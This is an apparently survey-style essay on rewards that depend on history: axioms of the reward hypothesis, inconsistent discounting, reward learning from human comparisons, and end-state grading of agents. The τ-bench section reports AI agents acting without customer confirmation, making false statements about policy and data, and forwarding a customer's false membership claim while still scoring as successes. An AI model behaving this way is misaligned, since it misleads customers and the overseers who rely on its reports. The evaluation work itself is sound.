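where τ is the rest of the run and each step has both a reward r and a positive multiplier m. The multipliers can have surprising effects. Suppose the upper path at the first fork earns 1 but multiplies everything afterwards by 0.1, while the lower path earns 0 and has a multiplier of 1. At the second fork, the upper path earns 5 and the lower path 4. Taking the upper path twice is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and taking the lower path twice is worth 4.

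A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so the score is the sum of the rewards and two upper paths outscore two lower ones 6 to 4. Under a still stronger axiom, only the first and last states matter, and the score reduces to a difference of potentials, the same form as a shaping reward without discounting. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number.

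### Is it irrational to care about the past?

A state can contain everything needed to predict the future and still omit something that matters to the designer, as the battery charge did for the owner of the overheating robot. This weakens Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's argument that memorylessness is reasonable, which is that a state sufficient for predicting the future should also be sufficient for comparing futures. The two-button preference is no more irrational than wanting a right shoe that matches the left one, and it satisfies the four standard axioms because the expected score ranks every gamble.

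*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) also supports this view. It models people whose preferences depend on their past, for example because they have developed habits. Their preferences are still complete, transitive and consistent over time. Consistency here means that if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, it is at least as good now.

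Haskell also derives the smallest record of the past that such preferences require. Two histories can share a record if they end in the same state, are equally good under every possible continuation, and remain so after any further step. In the two-room example, if the score counts only future presses, the record would hold only the last button pressed. The result covers only problems with a fixed end, and applying it requires knowing the whole preference, as choosing the request bit did in the coffee example.

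On this view, a violation of the fifth axiom usually means that the state is too small, not that the designer is confused. Bowling and colleagues offer much the same remedy by letting the reward depend on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. If the designer's observations include the last button, the two-button preference satisfies the axiom. They add that Abel and others later resolved the original example with a simple way to construct a larger state.

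However, a larger state does not help with every preference. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses 0 or 1. Its designer values the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of what the agent received guarantees a total of 1 and is worth 1. The agent must therefore base its choice on the number it received. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state.

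This can make the wanted policy best, but the variance penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 1 is better than a certain total of 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 reverses the order, because the first is then worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 while the second is still worth 0. No reward can fully represent this preference, even if it depends on the entire history.

### What remains of the reward hypothesis

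The two-button task is not a counterexample to the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on the whole history. In that case, the four standard axioms are enough. If the reward may depend only on the current state, the task is a counterexample unless one also accepts the fifth axiom as a condition on what counts as a goal.

Recent work has questioned the other axioms as well. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop continuity, which someone violates by refusing to accept any risk of a disaster, however small, in exchange for other benefits. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority. They keep memorylessness, though, so the preference for matching choices remains inexpressible. (*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) takes the two-state task as a reason to study several rewards at once.)

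In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat the axioms as choices rather than settled requirements. They compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning, and consider it an open question which rules should connect the two. They also restate the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no state-only reward can express. This claim is stronger than the original and false for very small environments. For example, with one state and two actions, a designer can accept only the first action, only the second, or both, and a state-only reward can express all three options.

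## Playing first and working afterwards

In the cases so far, somebody cared about the order of events or about how one choice fits another. History can matter even when nobody has such preferences. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) combines two goals, each of which a state-only reward can express, and shows that the combination needs a record of the past.

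An agent chooses between work and play at every step. There is only one state, so the agent's choices never change its situation. Play earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about playing now. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway and working tomorrow is nearly as good as working today. The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted rewards from work and play.

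| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play on the first step and work on every step after that. On the first step, play adds 0.5 to the total, while work would add 0.3. On the second step, work adds 0.27, while play would add only 0.25, and work continues to add more than play on every later step.

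Suppose the agent plays once and then decides again by the same method. It is in the same state as before, so it reaches the same conclusion, to play now and start working tomorrow. It plays again, puts off work again, and ends up with 1.00. Pitis calls this the "Procrastinator's Peril".

An ordinary state-only reward avoids the procrastination but also misses the best plan. With one state, such a reward consists of one number for play and one for work, so either playing forever is best, or working forever is, or everything ties. The designer can get 3.00 this way but has no means of making a single round of play the unique best. The corridor had the same problem. With two discount factors, however, playing k times and then working is worth

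1 − 0.5ᵏ + 3 × 0.9ᵏ.

The two powers shrink at different rates, so the value can rise at first and fall later.

### Why one discount factor cannot serve both goals

Pitis's general result starts from four requirements for the combined preference:

- It satisfies the four standard axioms for choice under uncertainty.
- It is dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preference between two plans for tomorrow is still the preference tomorrow.
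- It satisfies Pareto indifference, meaning that two plans are equally good overall if they are equally good by every individual objective.
- It meets two technical conditions. The method of combining must work for any set of individual preferences, and each objective must make some difference to the result.

The individual objectives must satisfy the first two requirements themselves. Pitis proves that no combined preference can then satisfy all four.

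In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the standard axioms and Pareto indifference hold, the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every situation. The standard axioms and dynamic consistency together imply that the value of a plan today is today's reward plus some discount factor γ times its value tomorrow.

To see the conflict, compare two plans that differ only from tomorrow onwards. Let D_play and D_work be the differences between them in play value and work value, as measured tomorrow. With equal weights, the overall difference is D_play + D_work tomorrow and 0.5 D_play + 0.9 D_work today. Consistency therefore requires

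0.5 D_play + 0.9 D_work = γ (D_play + D_work)

for every such pair of plans. If the plans tie on play, D_play is zero and γ must be 0.9. If they tie on work, γ must be 0.5. It cannot be both.

In the example, one plan is to play tomorrow and then work, and the other is to work from tomorrow onwards. D_play is 0.5 and D_work is −0.3. Tomorrow, the plan with play will be ahead by 0.2, but today it is behind by 0.02.

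If both objectives had the same discount factor, the conflict would disappear. Even different discount factors do not always lead to bad behaviour. If work earned 0.6 instead of 0.3, it would beat play on every step, and a state-only reward could make working forever the best policy.

The combined reward depends on history because the relative weight of play and work should change over time. Seen from the first step, a round of play loses half its value with each step of delay, while a round of work loses only a tenth. Their relative weight now therefore depends on how long ago the agent started, which the state doesn't include. Pitis describes the missing information as a record of past play. But with constant discount factors, the number of elapsed steps is enough, since even an agent that worked on the first step should work on the second. The agent's past actions matter only if the discount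 factors depend on them, which the general version of the theorem allows.

### One extra number per objective

Pitis fixes this by adding a number y to the state for each objective. Each y starts at 1, and after every step the agent multiplies it by the objective's own discount factor divided by the combined discount factor. Each objective's new reward is its original reward times its y.

With a combined discount factor of 0.9, the number for work is always 1, and the number for play shrinks by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 per step:

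| Step | y for play | Reward for playing | Reward for working | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Play |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.3 | Work |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.3 | Work |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.3 | Work |

The agent now plays once and keeps working. With the single discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20, compared with 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.278 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 for playing twice. Both values are the same as in the original calculation.

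The theorem does not determine the combined discount factor, and Pitis treats the choice as an open normative question. The choice does not affect behaviour in this example. With a factor of 1, for instance, the second-step rewards are 0.25 and 0.27, which are 0.9 times the values in the table.

The agent also needs access to y or its own clock. Without either, the best it can do is play with some fixed probability q. This is worth 3 − 2q, which is highest when q = 0, so the agent should always choose to work. It then loses 0.20 compared with the best plan, much less than the procrastinator does.

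### Two owners of a hotel

The same problem arises when one agent acts for several people. In an example from Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The paper's formula gives these values, in millions of dollars:

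| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but their combined total is highest if they wait exactly two years before expanding. They receive identical payments, so memory is needed only because they differ in patience.

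A memoryless agent does best here by choosing at random. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, its expected total is 13.67, which is more than it would get by expanding at once or never expanding. (The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, which seems to be a slip, since that would give only 13.25.) Random choice never helps under a state-only reward, which confirms that no such reward gives this total.

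Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best plan needs only the state and a count of steps. After finitely many steps the count becomes unnecessary, because from then on the best plan is the one that suits the most patient person, with the others' preferences breaking ties. An efficient algorithm finds the plan unless two discount factors are extremely close, in which case the switch to ignoring the count may come very late. If the discount factor for play were 0.89 instead of 0.5, for example, the agent should play for 46 steps before starting work. If the policy must be memoryless, deciding whether any such policy reaches a given total is NP-hard.

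### What it costs to drop a requirement

One reply to Pitis is that everything should have the same discount factor. This removes the conflict, but in the example the agent then plays forever, because the reward of 0.5 for play is more than the 0.3 for work on every step if both shrink equally. If the designer lowers the reward for play to 0.1, so that playing forever is still worth 1.00 at a discount factor of 0.9, the agent works forever instead. No choice of rewards makes it play just once, since a shared discount factor turns the problem back into an ordinary state-only one. When the objectives belong to different people, using a single rate also means overruling how patient some of them are. Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" rate that could justify this.

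Another reply is to give up dynamic consistency. The procrastinator shows how this can go wrong, but keeping consistency means that the preferences held on the first step determine everything that follows. Pitis finds this hard to accept for an agent that serves several generations, since later generations would be bound by their ancestors' preferences. One compromise is to reset the tracked numbers to 1 every N steps, so that the agent plays once every N steps.

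Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting, which moves each number part of the way back to its starting value on every step. In the example, the rule for play becomes

new y = η × 0.556 × y + (1 − η),

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the original repair, and at η = 0 the agent procrastinates. By this formula, it still plays forever at η = 0.5, plays twice at 0.8, and plays once at anything above 0.9. Pitis also tried a version in which the agent's tastes shift over ten steps towards occasional play. With η = 0.95, the agent played once, worked for 23 steps and then played every tenth step. By the preferences of the first step, this was worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 for the plan that ignores the change of taste.

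Pareto indifference is harder to give up. Without it, the combined preference could favour one of two plans that are equally good for both work and play, for reasons unrelated to either. Pitis also considers a rule that treats all moments alike by averaging a memoryless policy's value over time. It selects working forever, which is worth 3.00 at every step. Playing once before working forever would raise the value at the first step to 3.20 and leave it at 3.00 afterwards, so the rule misses an improvement that makes no step worse.

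Economists have had a similar debate about groups whose members discount the future differently. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, recounts Jackson and Yariv's proof that if such a group shares one stream of consumption and respects unanimous preferences, it must either follow a single member or be inconsistent over time. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this conclusion relies on time invariance, the assumption that the group's preferences look the same from every date. Without that assumption, a group can be consistent without following a single member. They also argue that time invariance is often a bad assumption for groups.

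In Alcalá's own model, each person's weight changes every period in proportion to their discount factor, and the weights always add up to 1. If work and play start with equal weights, play has a weight of 0.357 and work has a weight of 0.643 on the second step. Playing is then worth 0.179 and working 0.193, so the agent works, as it does under Pitis's repair. The economists' solution also expands the state, because the weights become part of it.

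### Goals that are not weighted sums

Pitis adds up objectives with different discount factors. Skalse and Abate keep one discount factor and ask which other ways of combining rewards a state-only reward can reproduce. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, and prove that this is possible only if the combined goal ranks policies the same way as some weighted sum of the individual rewards.

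Every return is a weighted count of states and actions, so a combined return that depends only on the individual returns must be a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes ranking rewards in strict priority, meeting as many targets as possible, maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum, and maximising the lowest return.

Suppose a robot hands out four apples, one at a time, to Ann or Ben, and is meant to make the smaller of their two totals as large as possible. After three apples, Ann may have two and Ben one, or the other way round. The last apple should go to Ben in the first case and to Ann in the second, but the state is "one apple left" in both. Rewarding a weighted sum of the totals does not help, because if Ann's apples count for more, she gets all four, and if the weights are equal, giving her all four is as good as an even split. Rewarding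 a fixed order (Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben) works only until one apple goes to the wrong person. The designer can solve the problem by adding the difference between the totals to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the smaller total rises.

So this goal depends on history if it concerns what Ann and Ben actually receive. Skalse and Abate use a similar example to explain their result, but their theorem compares expected totals, and there the obstacle is different. A robot that tosses a coin for each apple gives each person two on average, which is the best possible result, and it needs no memory. If the ranking also covers policies with memory, even a reward that sees the whole history cannot express it. A robot that tosses a single coin and gives all four apples to the winner also gives each person two on average, so it ranks at the top, while always choosing Ann and always choosing Ben rank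 at the bottom. The reward would have to give the single toss a higher expected return than either of those policies, but the toss's expected return is the average of theirs.

A risk-averse owner's preference between two options can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose the owner's satisfaction is the square root of the total reward, and the agent can take either a certain 5 or an even chance of 11 or nothing. With nothing collected, the certain 5 is better, at √5 ≈ 2.24 against ½√11 ≈ 1.66. With 100 already collected, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two state-only rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. No state-only reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root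 of another's. If the state includes the total so far (and the number of steps, if there is discounting), the designer can set each step's reward to the change in the square root. Skalse and Abate also describe an exception: in a tree-shaped environment, a suitable reward can exist without these additions, because each state can be reached in only one way and so determines the history.

The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Imagine two buildings that differ only in one door, which locks behind the robot in the first building and opens from both sides in the second. If a robot in each building walks through the door, the two have identical histories, but only the one in the first building breaks the instruction. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They prove that a state-only reward can express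 any modal task in a single known environment, but that no single reward works in every environment if the task really depends on what is possible. For a known building, the designer can list the rooms from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory, because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that the designer does not know in advance. They sketch an agent that learns to estimate how easily it could get back from each state and is rewarded based on that estimate, but they have not tested it.

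## Learning a reward from people who judge whole sequences

Writing a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg is hard, but recognising a good attempt is easy, so researchers fit a reward function to people's judgements instead of having a designer write one. People judge whole sequences of behaviour, but the fitted reward function usually scores each step separately, so it cannot represent a judgement about order.

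### Adding up the steps in a clip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this method up to deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent's policy is a large neural network. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second network assigns a reward r̂(o,a) to every step, where o is the observation and a is the action. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then assumed to be

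P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of r̂ over the steps in each clip. If the sums are equal, P is 50 per cent. If clip 1 is ahead by 1, P is 73 per cent, and if it is ahead by 2, P is 88 per cent. This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting r̂ to minimise the sum of −ln P over those choices, where P is the predicted probability of each choice. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. Recent papers still use the formula, including *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) and *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025).

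### Two clips with the same steps

Suppose a nursing robot stands between a patient's bed and a dispenser of hand sanitiser. Its camera shows the same scene at every step, and clean hands look like dirty ones. In one clip, the robot disinfects its hands before examining the patient, and in another it disinfects them afterwards. Everybody prefers the first clip.

Let x be the reward for disinfecting and y the reward for examining. The two orders have equal sums, x + y and y + x, so the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that either is preferred. Each of these comparisons adds −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to the loss whatever x and y are. Even a thousand unanimous judgements therefore have no effect on the fitted reward, which is determined by other comparisons.

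Suppose people also compare the good clip with a clip in which the robot disinfects twice and with another in which it examines twice, and they always prefer the good clip. The first comparison pushes y above x, and the second pushes x above y. The table shows the best fit when the two comparisons are equally common and when the first is three times as common as the second.

| Clip that everybody rejects | Lead of the good clip | Predicted preference for the good clip, equal numbers | Predicted preference for the good clip, three to one |
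|---|---|---|---|
| Examine, disinfect | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Disinfect, disinfect | y − x | 50% | 75% |
| Examine, examine | x − y | 50% | 25% |

If the numbers are equal, the best fit is x = y, and an agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer one action over another. If the ratio is three to one, y exceeds x by ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so the agent examines the patient at every step and never disinfects its hands. Everyone who saw a clip of this behaviour rejected it.

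Christiano and colleagues note that their formula has no discounting, which one could interpret as an assumption that people do not care when things happen within a clip. They consider discounting a reasonable alternative. But if a discounted sum ranks the good clip above the reversed one (because x is larger than y), it also ranks disinfecting twice above both, as with the overheating robot.

They also mention that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations. In their experiments with Atari games, the reward depended on the last four observations. A window like this would let the nursing robot's reward detect an examination that closely follows disinfecting, but not one that comes many steps later. The backflip probably needed no such window, because the hopping robot's pose and speed show which part of the flip it is in.

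Longer clips do not solve the problem either. When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames in the simulated robot tasks, the method did much worse with the same number of comparisons. Clips provide more information per comparison, but the reward in these tasks scored one step at a time in both conditions. The reward's input is therefore separate from what the judge sees, just as it is separate from what the agent remembers.

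### Other models of how people compare clips

People may not add up rewards at all when they compare clips. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores that could explain their choices:

- The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, as in the formula above.
- The cumulative advantage adds up how each action compares with the best action available in its state.
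- The bootstrapped return adds to the partial return an estimate V of the rewards that will follow the clip's last state.

In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step to the left and has a partial return of −1. The other shows two steps towards the treasure and has a partial return of −2. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would choose the second. They would choose the first only if they believed that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out on the right, near the treasure.

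If this belief is wrong, a learner that uses the cumulative advantage may infer that the left edge itself is rewarding. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken V and still recover the right reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms, one of which is that a reward on states and actions can express the person's preferences over complete runs.

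That axiom already excludes preferences about order. The nursing robot's two clips contain the same steps and end in the same state, so they tie under all three scores. If reordered clips end in different states, V can score them differently, but only by how promising their last states are.

### Giving the reward model a memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop the assumption that people judge each step independently. In their model, the reward for a step also depends on a hidden memory h, which every step updates:

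total score = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), with hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The memory could represent the stage of a gymnastics routine or the mood of someone rating a personal assistant. It could also represent a bias, such as the tendency to judge a holiday by its best moments and its end.

They tested the idea on five tasks. In the first four, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state is only its position. It earns rewards in a treasure zone, but the amount depends on what happened earlier. The fifth is a modified version of the game Lunar Lander, in which the craft must spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

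Early and colleagues compared a memoryless network, which scores each step separately and adds up the results, with three recurrent networks, which carry two numbers from step to step as a memory. One recurrent network predicts the total score from its memory and takes the reward for each step to be the change in this prediction, much like the general construction by Bowling and colleagues. Another predicts each reward directly from the memory. The last also feeds the current step straight into the part that predicts the reward, so that the memory only has to store the past. It did best overall, and the table compares its mean squared errors with those of the memoryless network. (The errors for Lunar Lander are on a different scale.)

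| Task | What the reward depends on besides the present state | Error in total score: memoryless / with memory | Error in single rewards: memoryless / with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 / 0.6 | 0.217 / 0.073 |
| Moving | Where the treasure zone has moved to | 22.2 / 5.3 | 0.068 / 0.026 |
| Key | Whether the agent has fetched a key | 7.8 / 0.4 | 0.011 / 0.001 |
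| Charger | How long the agent has spent charging | 7.8 / 0.1 | 0.025 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | How long the craft has spent on the pad | 2.3 / 0.5 | 0.000075 / 0.000074 |

A control test supports the explanation that the missing memory causes the errors. The memoryless network predicted the rewards well when its input included the position of a switch, but failed when the position was hidden and the input showed only whether somebody pressed the switch to flip it.

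A network can predict the total reward well but the rewards for single steps badly. On the Timer task, the recurrent network that predicts only the total had an error of 3.2 for the total, compared with 130.8 for the memoryless network. But for single-step rewards, the recurrent network's error was 101.8, compared with 0.217 for the memoryless network. This matters in training because an agent learns from the single-step rewards.

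Early and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards from the recurrent networks and gave the agents the learned memory as part of their state. The network that did best in the table also produced the agents that earned the most true reward. On Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents outperformed agents trained with the true reward and the true hidden information. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three networks learned to collect the maximum reward of 49 for staying on the pad. Only those trained with the best network reliably learned to hover afterwards, which earned them about 200 more. Early and colleagues suggest that some errors in the learned reward may have made the task easier to learn.

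Agents that received the true reward but not the hidden information did badly because, like the robot that could not hear requests for coffee, they had too little memory to act on the reward. No agents were trained on the memoryless network's rewards, so the study measures how badly such a network predicts scores but not how badly an agent trained on those rewards would behave.

The labels also limit what the study can establish, because they came from programs that calculated the true total score of each run, which is much more informative than a person's choice between two clips. When Early and colleagues swapped some labels at random, the best network usually still outperformed the memoryless network trained on correct labels until they had swapped at least 30 per cent. The study therefore shows that a model can recover history-dependent rewards if they exist, but it gives no evidence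 of how often people's judgements depend on history.

### Rewarding the result alone

Some learned rewards leave out history on purpose. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to follow instructions such as "put a red circle above a blue square" on a small grid. Their method, AGILE, trains a reward model on instructions paired with finished arrangements, and uses the agent's own states as examples of unfinished ones. The model estimates the probability that the present state satisfies the instruction, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if this is above 50 per cent and 0 otherwise.

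Some of the agent's states are finished arrangements, and their number grows as the agent improves. Treating these as failures would make the reward model worse, so Bahdanau and colleagues discarded the 75 per cent of states with the highest scores from the model. The agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of runs, compared with 99.9 per cent for the best agent trained on a hand-written reward. Reaching that rate took more than 100,000 examples. With 8,000, the agent succeeded in only about 60 per cent of runs.

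Bahdanau and colleagues describe the reward model as learning what to do, while the policy learns how to do it. They see this separation as an advantage, because a description of the goal should remain valid when the environment changes and the agent needs a new route. This is reasonable for their instructions, since any route to the right arrangement is acceptable. But if the instruction were "put the red circle above the blue square without moving the square", an agent that moved the square and put it back would reach the same final state as one that left it alone, and both would earn the reward. More examples of finished arrangements would not help, because they don't show whether the square was moved along the way.

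### Pictures and videos of robots

In robotics, reward models increasingly judge camera images. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and explains what each kind of input can establish. A single frame can show how well the scene fits the goal, and a before-and-after pair can show the direction of change. A model can raise an alarm during a run from the frames recorded so far, and it can establish the outcome from the complete run.

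Methods of all these kinds are in use. *Large Reward Models* (2026) includes a completion reward that scores only the current image. *TimeRewarder* (2025) estimates the progress between two frames. *SOLE-R1* (2026) estimates progress from the first frame, a window of recent frames and its own previous estimate. In *CoRe* (2026), a vision-language model compares videos because single images may not express a preference adequately, but the reward learned from these comparisons still scores individual images. As in the nursing example, the judge sees the order of events, but the reward does not depend on it.

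In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving a model additional frames. Their basic model compares a before image with an after image, and also receives pictures of the start and the goal. They point out that similar images can correspond to different amounts of progress, for example when a task repeats a movement or when contact between objects is out of view. A second version also receives frames from before and between the two images being compared.

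They scored both versions by how well the estimated progress followed the order of the frames, with 1 as a perfect score. The additional frames raised the average from 0.967 to 0.986. In scenes altered in ways that should not affect progress, such as a new background or a partly hidden object, they raised it from 0.906 to 0.958. Both increases more than halved the distance to a perfect score.

These gains are weaker evidence that history helps than they seem. In the altered scenes, the extra frames came from the original successful run, so they served as a reference rather than a record of what had happened in the altered scene. The score is also weak in general because, as Liang and colleagues point out, any estimate that simply rises with time will agree with the order of the frames in a successful run.

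Robo-Dopamine 2.0 also uses its progress estimate as a potential for reward shaping. As in the corridor, shaping can make a task easier to learn, but a preference about order would still have to come from the task's own reward.

Liang and colleagues built a test from 1,117 videos of real robots, including runs in which the robot achieved something and later lost it. Across 27 reward models, step-by-step scores followed the general course of a run more closely than the actual state of the task. An earlier Robo-Dopamine model detected fewer than half of these losses.

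One remedy is to train on videos that run backwards. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to prefer a clip of a successful run to a version that rewinds part of the way or plays entirely in reverse. The fully reversed clip contains the same frames, so scoring each frame separately and adding up the scores would give both clips the same total. Robometer can learn the difference because it processes both videos in full before choosing, and its progress estimate at each frame uses all the frames up to that point. But real setbacks rarely look like reversed video. A dropped cup falls and stays on the floor, whereas in a rewound clip the gripper carries it back to where it was.

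Parac and Ardon add an image-based estimate of progress to their reward machine, so the estimate only has to cover progress towards the next stage.

### Scoring an answer or a single turn

Reward models for language models can usually take order into account, even though many of them also use the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they usually compare complete answers. The model gives each full answer one score instead of adding up scores for separate steps. Two recipes with the same instructions in a different order are different texts, so they can receive different scores. Whether those scores reflect the order correctly depends on the training data.

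The problem returns if the reward model scores each turn of a conversation separately. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and several turns later asks for a cake recipe. A recipe with almonds may be an excellent reply to the last message, and a model given only that message and the reply cannot penalise it for ignoring the allergy.

Adding up the scores of separate turns also loses their order. Suppose an assistant helps someone replace a light switch in two replies, one warning them to turn off the power and one explaining the wiring. If the reward model scores each reply on its own, the total is the same whichever comes first. If it also sees the conversation so far, it can score the wiring instructions lower when no warning came before them.

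## Language-model agents graded on the final state

A reward model that reads a whole conversation can account for the order of events, but many tests of language-model agents check only the result. Such an agent does a task by exchanging messages with a user and calling tools, for example to search for flights or update a database. The record of these messages and calls is its trace. End-state grading ignores the trace and compares the final database with the correct one.

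*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to move a booking to 7 March. The change may cost $50, and the agent should get the customer's confirmation before making it. Suppose one agent states the fee, waits for a "yes" and then changes the booking, while another changes it immediately. If the customer would have agreed, both agents leave the database in the same state and get the same grade.

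In the corridor, an agent without memory could not count its own waits. The airline's agent can read the whole conversation, so it can easily tell whether the customer has said yes. The grader has no memory of the conversation and checks only the final state, so giving the agent more memory would not change its grade.

End-state grading can encourage the agent to ask whether a customer accepts a fee when the answer could change the correct result. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10 per cent of customers would refuse, and that asking makes 2 per cent of conversations run out of turns and fail. An agent that asks gets the database right in 98 per cent of runs, and one that doesn't ask gets it right in 90 per cent. But if every customer would agree, asking lowers the score from 100 to 98 per cent. The grade rewards asking only for the information it brings, whereas the airline wants the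 agent to ask every customer.

### How τ-bench scores a run

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent receives tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. According to Cao and colleagues, τ-bench supports several kinds of check. Database and status checks concern the state that the agent leaves behind. Action checks look at the trace, to see whether the agent made the expected tool calls. Other checks are written in ordinary language, such as "Agent should not cancel reservation PEP4E0", and some tasks also check whether the agent told the customer certain facts.

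τ-bench therefore does not rely purely on the end state, but the checks that count vary from task to task. One airline task counted the database and the facts the customer had to hear, but it listed no such facts, so the database alone decided the score. Another required only that the agent look up the customer's profile and leave the database unchanged. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which showed a regular membership. It then handed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member, as the customer had falsely claimed, and received full marks.

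### Successes that hide a violation

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. They then had GPT-5 read each trace, together with the policy and the expected outcome, and judge six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
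- whether it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each judgement is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The new score is τ-bench's own score (1 or 0) multiplied by all six judgements, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. The arrows in the table show how the results change when violations count.

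| Domain and model | Successful runs | Successes with a violation | Tasks passed in all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

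The ranking also changes, with Mistral ahead of Kimi on the retail tasks by τ-bench's own score but behind it when violations count. The drop in the last column is steep partly because a task now passes only if all four trials avoid all six kinds of violation. This stricter score also weights all violations equally, so misstating a baggage allowance counts as much as charging a customer without permission.

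Many of the violations are false statements rather than skipped steps. In the airline runs, false statements about the policy or the data made up 35 per cent of GPT-5's violations, 65 per cent of Kimi's and 55 per cent of Mistral's. Actions that broke the policy made up 24 to 35 per cent. A rule about the order of tool calls would not catch a false statement, but the grader still needs a record of the past to detect one. To check a quoted fare, for example, it has to compare the agent's message with what the booking system returned earlier.

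Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124. In most of the seven errors, the judge misread a correct action or blamed the agent for a fault in the simulation. But the check covered only flagged runs, so it does not show how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations could skew the comparison between models because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents. If it tends to overlook its own mistakes, its rate of 27 per cent is too low.

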